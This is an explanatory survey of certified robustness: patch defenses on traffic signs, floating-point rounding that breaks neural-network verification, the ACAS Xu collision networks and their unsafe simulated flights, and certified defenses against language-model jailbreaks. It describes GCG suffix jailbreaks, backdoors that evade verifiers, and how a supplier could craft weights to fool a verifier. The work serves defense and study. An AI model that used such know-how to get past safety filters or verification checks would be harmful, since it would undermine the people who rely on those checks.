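Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, against a single square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test pictures. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. For the smaller of two networks, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures. The defense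 even lowered accuracy on pictures with adversarial patches, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the larger network.

Training the networks on pictures with two masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for the larger. The larger network correctly classified 85.7% of pictures with actual patches, but Saxena and colleagues computed those patches against the undefended network. The 60.0% is the safer figure because it also covers patches designed to beat the defense.

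It is less clear how the network can recognize a sign whose centre is hidden. Saxena and colleagues write that the training forces it to rely on peripheral cues. If those cues are specific to the dataset, as the number of bright pixels may be in MNIST, the certificates may be of little use for signs on a road. All the patches in this study were digital, although stickers had been used on a real stop sign nine years earlier.

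PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean pictures with known labels, and PatchCleanser does not claim to guarantee the label of any individual picture in use. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the defender tries to certify received pictures. The obvious approach is to replace the true label with the classifier's own answer and require the prediction under every pair of masks to match it. But if a patch has changed the answer on a picture that was certifiable when clean, masking the patch restores the original label, so the test fails. This prevents the false certificates that the Shadow Attack produced, as long as the attacker stays within the stated set, but the defender also cannot get a certificate for the correct label of an attacked picture.

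MRCert solves this by applying up to four masks at a time to recover and certify the label of a patched picture. On ImageNet pictures where a patch had fooled the underlying classifier, it recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16×16 patches and 24.8% with 32×32 patches. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert does worse than PatchCURE on clean pictures, certifying 39.5% against 32×32 patches compared with PatchCURE's 53.4%.

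The guarantee for received pictures assumes that each picture is clean or has a single patch of limited size. Two patches are much harder to handle. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the best smoothing-based defense could certify a single 224×224 picture against two patches of 48×48 pixels, which together cover 9% of the picture. With PatchCleanser's default grid, the four masks needed for two patches of that size could hide 47% of the picture.

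## Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The attacks described so far exploited what a perturbation set contains or leaves out. A certificate can also fail inside a well-chosen set, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic while the deployed program rounds after almost every operation.

### How a program loses a signal

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even ones. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule rounds it to 16,777,216. A program that adds 16,777,216 to a signal of 1 and then subtracts it therefore gets 0 instead of 1.

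Consider a classifier with one input x and the score

s = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

The program returns "A" if the score s is positive and "B" otherwise. In exact arithmetic the constants cancel and s = x − 0.5. If x can move by up to 0.1 from 1, the score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which proves the label A for the whole set. But the 32-bit program computes s = −0.5 at x = 1 and returns B. At x = 1.1 the first sum rounds up to 16,777,218, so the score is 1.5 and the program returns A, giving two inputs in the certified set different labels.

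Rounding can also affect the certifier, which is a program too. If the certifier rounds a radius up, the certificate covers a slightly larger region than the proof supports, even when the network's arithmetic is exact.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the robustness question to a commercial optimization program. A complete verifier leaves no safety margin, since it certifies an input even when some image in the ball almost reaches the decision boundary. Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, so that each ball contained an image almost exactly on the boundary. They then randomly changed that image, by at most 2×10⁻⁷ per pixel at each step, until rounding errors changed the label.

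They tried this attack on 32 MNIST images at an L∞ radius of 0.1 and 32 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Each network ran in five implementations, which perform the same calculation in different ways. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. It always worked when the correct class's score led by less than 8.3×10⁻⁷, and the largest lead it overcame was 3.2×10⁻⁴. An implementation with a faster but less precise convolution method accounted for 32 of the successes.

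CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to fool. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds protected it from rounding errors. Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to get a false certificate from CROWN. One of the network's two output scores is fixed at 10⁻⁷, and the other is always zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can push the second score above the first, and the attack found inputs where this happens for all five implementations. Extra layers can then scale up the scores so that they look ordinary.

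### Violations around unaltered images

The images with false certificates in that study were darkened test images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations inside the certified radius of unmodified test images. Their attack moves an image straight towards the decision boundary, stops just short of the certified L2 radius and tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

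For a linear classifier, the radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the exact distance to the decision boundary, so if rounding makes the computed radius too large, a perturbation within it can change the label. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, a handwritten "1" had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller change, of length 333.6087764918924, made the classifier label it "0".

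The next table gives the results on MNIST. For the neural networks, the percentages cover images for which the attack had found a nearby image with a different label.

| Certifier | Model | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits | Up to 23.2%, depending on the pair |
| β-CROWN | Network with one hidden neuron, digits 0 and 1 | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
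| Mixed-integer solver | Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | Same size, trained with no negative hidden weights | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

These rates are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. Jin and colleagues first found the altered image and then asked the verifier to certify a radius equal to its distance from the original. This tested each verifier at the boundary, where rounding errors matter most, rather than at a standard radius. They also measured that distance with ordinary floating-point software, which can round it down, so some of the altered images may lie just outside the certified set. When they required the true distance to be within the radius, the highest rate for the linear digit classifiers fell from 23.2% to 0.16%. They didn't run this stricter test on the neural networks.

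They also report success rates of up to 21.1% against randomized smoothing, but many of those successes may have nothing to do with rounding. The highest rate came from using only 100 noisy copies per image. With 10,000 copies at the same noise level, it fell to 4.8%, which suggests that sampling error caused many of the successes.

The rounding errors ranged from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1,000. The largest occurred in a linear model with inputs of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths, and was small relative to the model's certified radius of more than 10¹⁶. But subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius does not work, because the right margin depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could construct a classifier that remained vulnerable with a margin of 0.1.

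### Three flaws in one certifier

Ordinary programming errors can do far more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues had released for their globally robust networks. The program relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the gap between two output scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads every other by more than L·ε, no input change of length ε can alter the label. With a lead of 3 and L = 5, for example, the certified radius is 0.6. If the program underestimates L, it will certify inputs that aren't robust.

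One bug did this for networks with small weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a number that could itself be much smaller. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network's behaviour stayed essentially the same, but the computed constants became far too small. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the true figure was at most 13%.

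The other bug affected inputs for which every class gets the same score. These inputs lie on the decision boundary, but the program certified them at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified everything.

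Even without these flaws, the program's method would not be sound, because it approaches each layer's Lipschitz constant from below and may stop too early.

### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a formal specification. Their specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then no change of length ε or less to any input that produces that output can alter the label. The proof covers both the calculation of the Lipschitz constants and the final comparison. The program uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic does not round, and it approximates each constant from above.

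The proof takes some standard facts about matrices and vectors as axioms. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each neuron. It also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, though Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that deployed networks do not.

On the same trained networks, the verified program's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the older program's estimate. However, computing the constants with exact fractions took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The restriction to simple networks also lowers certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network reached 36.0% at an L2 radius of 0.141, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite.

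Murray, one of the three, later tested the remaining assumption in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) and found that the verified program issued false certificates for all three networks used in 2025. The radii were only about 4×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁶, and the inputs were specially constructed to lie near the decision boundary. At the standard radii, a search around every certified test image found no violations.

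Murray then tampered with the networks, using the trick from the one-input example above. Adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but multiplies the rounding errors by about a million. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The search found false certificates for 24 of them. For similarly altered Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, it found 204 and 370. The 2025 proof does not cover these networks, because they have biases, but the program's calculations do not reveal the problem, because biases do not affect the Lipschitz constants.

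### Networks that react to the hardware

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. A program that adds 512 ones and then a very large constant keeps all 512, but one that starts with the constant can lose them all. Graphics processors split sums into parts that run in parallel, so the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together.

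Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in an MNIST network. They added neurons that compute such a sum and disrupt the network's answers if the result reveals a particular order or precision. On the same graphics processor and software, one of these networks had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

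Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including two that other researchers had presented as sound under floating-point arithmetic. All eight missed a backdoor that reacts to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit precision. All eight also missed a backdoor based on the sum of 512 ones, although it did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested. The verifiers' bounds held for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but not for every way of running it.

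### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy for rounding in the certifier is interval arithmetic, which interval bound propagation also uses. The certifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, then reports the lower limit of the radius. This change reduced the success rate of Jin and colleagues' attack on randomly generated linear classifiers to zero. Interval arithmetic does not fully solve the problem of rounding in the network, because limits computed for one order of addition may not hold for another. Szász and colleagues proved this and suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

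Murray's solution is to calculate the largest rounding error the network can make and subtract it from the winning score's lead. The lead must then exceed

L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ limits the error in the lead at the original input and E₂ the error anywhere in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace these terms, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its error limits hold for any order of addition within a layer, which addresses part of Szász and colleagues' objection, but the user must still specify the precision.

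The table shows the effect on certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. The last column includes measurements from a more precise 64-bit run of the same network, which give tighter error limits.

| Network and L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

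Accounting for rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half before the measurements recover some of it. An older verifier, ERAN, lost much more on that network, falling from 41.3% certified accuracy to 3.0%, even though Murray accounted for only part of the rounding in its case. Both tools kept all their certified accuracy on 64-bit networks but could not certify any input on 16-bit networks.

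Murray proved the theory behind the new certifier with a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The 2025 program's code was verified, but it relied on an unrealistic assumption about the network. The new theory also assumes standard rounding rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does not follow them for extremely small 32-bit numbers, so Murray ran the experiments without it.

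Another approach is to verify the network's actual code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on such code and noted that they scale poorly to large networks. According to Murray, the largest network they tested had 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the problems.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error. The network then behaves exactly as the proof assumes, but researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

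### Whether rounding matters in practice

For an ordinary 32-bit network from a trusted source, rounding is a minor concern. Murray's search at standard radii found no violations, although a search cannot prove that none exist. The violations that Jin and colleagues found are also of little use to an attacker, because someone who can change an image by 333.6087764918924 can probably change it by 333.7, which the certificate does not cover.

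The risk is greater when the network comes from someone else. If a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside model, a dishonest supplier has a reason to contrive weights that exploit rounding or a bug in the verifier. An accuracy test would not reveal Murray's alteration to an MNIST network, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. It would reveal Szász and colleagues' backdoor only if it used the same hardware and software as the deployed system and processed the same number of images at a time.

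Lower precision also increases the risk without tampering. When Murray ran the three original networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, several thousand times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. These radii are well below the standard ones, but hardware that runs large models commonly uses 16-bit formats. Murray's certifier cannot yet certify anything at that precision.

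## Aircraft collision networks: verified properties and unsafe flights

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a collision-avoidance system gives a new answer every second, and each answer changes the flight path and therefore the next input. In one of the best-known cases of neural network verification, researchers proved that a set of small collision-avoidance networks gives the right answer in certain situations. Others later found whole flights in which the same networks steer an aircraft into a near collision.

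### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose logic is a large table of numbers, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest. Engineers compute these values with a probabilistic model of how both aircraft will move. A collision carries a large penalty and each alert a smaller one, so the table balances safety against unnecessary alerts.

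The table for horizontal turns takes up more than 2 GB, too much for current avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table and found in simulation that the networks performed as well as the original. Together, 45 such networks need less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities determine which network to use. One is the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the other is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, with nine. The network gives a score to each of five advisories, and the lowest score wins:

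- clear of conflict, which means no turn;
- weak left or weak right, a turn of 1.5 degrees per second;
- strong left or strong right, a turn of 3 degrees per second.

The networks are an early research prototype. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, the operational system uses certified lookup tables. Failures of the networks therefore do not show that aircraft in service are unsafe.

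### Ten properties of single advisories

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and tested it on these networks. To check a property, the verifier searches for an input that violates it, splitting a ReLU into separate cases for positive and negative inputs only when necessary. If no violation exists, the property holds for every input in its region. That region replaces S(x) in the certificate formula, but it is a range of flight situations rather than a ball around one input.

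Property 3, for example, applies when all of the following are true:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- it lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the drone;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

In that case, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, so it must order a turn. The next table lists all ten properties.

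| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: a turn | 42 | Held |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: a turn | 42 | Held |
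| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

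Katz, Barrett and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. They considered the violation of property 8 an error to be fixed by retraining, because the network disagreed with the lookup table. They also noted that their verifier could not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic.

The five researchers had proposed the ten properties themselves, and two of them, Julian and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks. They knew the system well, but some of the regions are poor tests of safety. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, a near mid-air collision, whatever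 the network advises. Property 5 covers only distances of 250 to 400 feet at the same altitude, where the near collision has already happened.

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when some of these proofs took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still used the ten properties, over the same regions, as a benchmark of 186 tests, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

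### Searching backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advisory turns the drone and the new position becomes the next input. They asked whether any flight that begins with the intruder outside the networks' range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) can end in a near mid-air collision.

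The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that also keeps its speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real intruders turn and sensors have errors, so a proof under these assumptions would be weak evidence that the system is safe in practice. A counterexample is still strong evidence of a flaw, because a safe system would have to cope with at least this easy case.

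Simulating flights forwards would mean trying an enormous number of starting positions, so Bak and Tran began with the near collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into small cells according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the vertical separation was changing. Their first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
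3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on each grid state. They kept only the states in which a network would actually have given that advisory.
4. They repeated the calculation from the remaining states, going back one second each time.
5. They stopped when no states were left, which rules out that near collision, or when they reached a state outside the networks' range, which completes an unsafe flight.

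Rounding leaves only a finite number of inputs to check, but it also changes the system. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the unsafe flights on the original networks without rounding. If a near collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. They usually found a genuine counterexample in less than a minute.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In one counterexample, the drone flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. For seven seconds, the advisory is clear of conflict. Then, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, the advisory changes to a weak right turn. Every later advisory is also a right turn, weak or strong, and 54 seconds after the first turn advisory the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have missed each other by about 4,260 feet if the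 drone had flown straight.

This flight seems to contradict property 6, which, as described in words, requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved the property for the same network that orders the first turn here. The distance, the direction and both speeds are within the property's limits. But the formal version of the property also restricts the intruder's relative heading to a range of 0.005 radians, less than a thousandth of a full circle, and this intruder's heading lies outside that range. The proof is correct, but it covers far fewer situations than the description in words.

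Such flights are rare. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters and found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 88,000, when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. The rate was about one in 21 million when the vertical separation was changing. No drone in a simulated near collision flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

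The usual measure of risk compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran did not analyse the lookup tables, so their result doesn't show whether the compression caused the unsafe flights or the tables would have steered the drone the same way.

### Why single decisions do not add up

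Larger regions would have exposed the first turn as a violation of property 6, but they might not have made the system safe. A weak turn lasting one second changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees, which is harmless when the intruder is ten miles away. The near collision came from more than fifty such advisories in a row. Whether one advisory is safe depends on the ones that follow, which a property of single decisions does not cover.

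Let s be the state of both aircraft, N(s) the network's advisory and F(s, N(s)) the state one second later. The properties that Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked have the form

**for every s in R, N(s) meets a condition,**

where R is the chosen region. Safety requires that no sequence of steps from a permitted starting state ever reaches an unsafe state. A property of single decisions can prove this if there is a set K that contains every starting state but no unsafe state, and for which

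**for every s in K, F(s, N(s)) is also in K.**

A flight that starts in K therefore stays in K, however long it lasts, which makes K an invariant. The ten regions don't form an invariant, since they leave out most starting states and nobody has proved that a flight stays inside them. Finding an invariant also requires a world model, here a few equations for how aircraft turn and move.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) applied this idea to similar networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. They used an invariant from an earlier proof about aircraft motion to derive which advisories are safe in each state, then checked the networks against that condition. When the intruder flew level, the networks were safe if the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but unsafe after the other six advisories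 tested. In one unsafe case, the network reverses an instruction to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two cases that had been safe.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it doesn't cover clear-of-conflict advisories, so a network that always returned "clear of conflict" would pass the test without preventing any collisions.

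### Other guarantees for whole flights

Bak and Tran proved safety after restricting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, so an operator would have to add that step to the real system. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near collision using the original networks.

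An earlier proof, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), covers a simplified system with smaller networks. According to Bak and Tran, the method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead proves that the probability of a near mid-air collision is less than 0.0605 under its model of aircraft motion. The actual probability may be much lower, but a guarantee that allows a 6% risk is of little practical use.

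Newer methods are meant to make closed-loop proofs easier for neural controllers in general. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines a forward analysis from the starting states with a backward analysis from the target states, because each has limitations on its own.

### The lookup table as the specification

Another approach is to require the compressed system to give the same advisories as the lookup table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 99% of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. High average accuracy can therefore hide frequent disagreement on turn advisories, which matter most.

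They then stored the tables' advisories exactly in compact binary decision diagrams. Each diagram takes up less than 3 MB, compared with 944 MB for the original table, which weakens the case for using neural networks at all. But the diagrams omit the scores, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on these diagrams and report that four fail for at least one of the five tables, but properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories that the original versions did not cover. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so it is unclear how closely the check matched the original wording. Property 8 holds for the table, which supports the earlier conclusion that the network was wrong. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the property should count as correct when the two disagree,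 since engineers wrote both.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the networks but add a small table of every grid state where the network gives the wrong advisory. The system consults this table first and uses the network for all other states. In tests on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, the best networks reproduced at least 97% of the original table, and the added table corrected the rest. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point, but not necessarily between grid points. Its safety also depends on the original table, because an exact copy repeats any advisories that lead to a near collision.

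## Certificates against jailbreaks of language models

The aircraft networks take five numbers as input, so a verifier can at least specify exactly which situations a proof covers. A language model takes text, and nobody has a formula for all the ways to phrase the same request. Attackers exploit this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon.

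A certificate against jailbreaks proves that a system that refuses a plainly worded harmful request also refuses every altered version of it in some set. Ideally, the set would contain every prompt that asks for the same content.

### Why text has no obvious ball of harmless changes

Small changes to a photograph's pixel values usually don't change what it shows. In text, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning with one edit, and a paraphrase can replace every word of a request without changing its meaning. An edit-distance ball large enough to contain the paraphrase also contains many harmless questions.

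Limiting the attacker to changes that nobody notices doesn't fit jailbreaks either. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that a user trying to get past a model's safeguards has no reason to hide the alteration. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known automated attack, appends a string of gibberish that any reader would spot. This resembles the spam and malware row in Gilmer and colleagues' table, where the attacker may submit anything that still carries the payload.

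The first certificates based their perturbation sets on how the GCG attack builds prompts. They assume that the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string at the end.

### Erase-and-Check

Erase-and-Check, a method by Kumar and colleagues, filters prompts before they reach the language model. A classifier labels the whole prompt as harmful or safe, then the prompt without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on until d tokens are gone. If it labels any of these versions harmful, the system refuses the prompt.

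Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens, the attacker appends 3, and d is 5. The filter checks the full 15-token prompt and the versions with 1 to 5 tokens removed from the end. The 12-token version is the original request. If the filter flags it, the system refuses the prompt, whatever the 3 appended tokens were. If the attacker appends 6 tokens, the shortest version has 13 tokens and still contains one of the attacker's, so the proof no longer applies.

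For a harmful request P, the perturbation set is

**S(P) = { P + a : a has at most d tokens }.**

For any collection of harmful requests, the theorem guarantees that Erase-and-Check flags at least as large a share after such an attack as the filter flags before it. The perturbation set for d = 20 is far too large to search, but the defense needs only 21 checks per prompt.

Measuring the certified detection rate therefore requires only running the filter on bare requests, without any attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. These rates hold for any d. A larger d takes more computing time and causes more false alarms, because the filter may wrongly flag any of the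 extra versions of a safe prompt. Up to d = 30, the system let through at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter.

The deletions make a real difference. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without them, using 20-token suffixes, it missed every harmful prompt.

The guarantee doesn't cover attempts to make a safe prompt look harmful, which Kumar and colleagues consider pointless for a user. That is fair when users write their own prompts, but a document they paste in could contain text that somebody else planted to get the request blocked.

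Kumar and colleagues also certify two larger sets. In one, the attacker inserts a single block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, and in the other, scatters single tokens throughout it. For a received prompt of 20 tokens and d = 6, the filter has to check 7 versions for a suffix attack, 106 for one inserted block and 60,460 for scattered tokens. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average, even with the small classifier. All three sets keep every token of the original request in its original order, so a reworded request is outside all of them. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

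### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The defense makes N copies of a prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and an automatic judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. The system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict, counting a tie as safe.

The idea came from the observation that changing a tenth of a GCG suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Robey and colleagues turned this observation into an assumption called k-instability. A suffix is k-unstable for a given model if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and works otherwise.

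Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the system gives a safe answer is then

**Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.**

With three copies, at least two have to be safe. For α = 0.7, the probability of this is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343, or 78.4%. With ten copies, at least five have to be safe, and the probability rises to 95.3%. But when α is low, the vote can make a safe answer less likely. For α = 0.3, the ten-copy system gives a safe answer only 15.0% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy.

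The value of α depends on k and on how many changes land in the suffix. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defense rewrites 16 characters. If the suffix is 8-unstable, at least 8 of the rewritten characters must be in the suffix and differ from the originals for the attack to fail, which happens with probability 0.78. The paper's formula for α contains an error, so this value uses the standard count of how many positions fall in the suffix. With ten copies, the defense then gives a safe answer 99.0% of the time.

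Erase-and-Check defines its perturbation set by the text alone, so anyone can check whether a given alteration belongs to it. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only k-unstable suffixes, and whether a suffix is k-unstable depends on how the model responds, so each one has to be tested. An attacker who finds a suffix that isn't k-unstable is outside the certificate's scope, so the certificate comes close to assuming that the defense can stop the attack.

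In tests, SmoothLLM worked well against GCG, the attack it was built for. When the defense swapped characters in more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM also halved the success of PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, though the theorem doesn't cover that result. But with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

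### The August 2026 audit

Many jailbreaks are fluent text with no suffix, and the harm lies in what the text as a whole asks for. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether six defenses work against such prompts. They took 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, ran them on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without a provider's moderation, and collected 13,800 records. Before looking at the data, they wrote down the assumption behind each defense and the results they expected if that assumption failed.

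The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded against each model.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check by deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. Attacks succeeded at a mean rate of 13.16% at all three limits (79 of 600 attempts), compared with 80 successes without the defense. The shortened versions of a prompt were either all judged safe or all judged unsafe, so deleting more text never changed the verdict.

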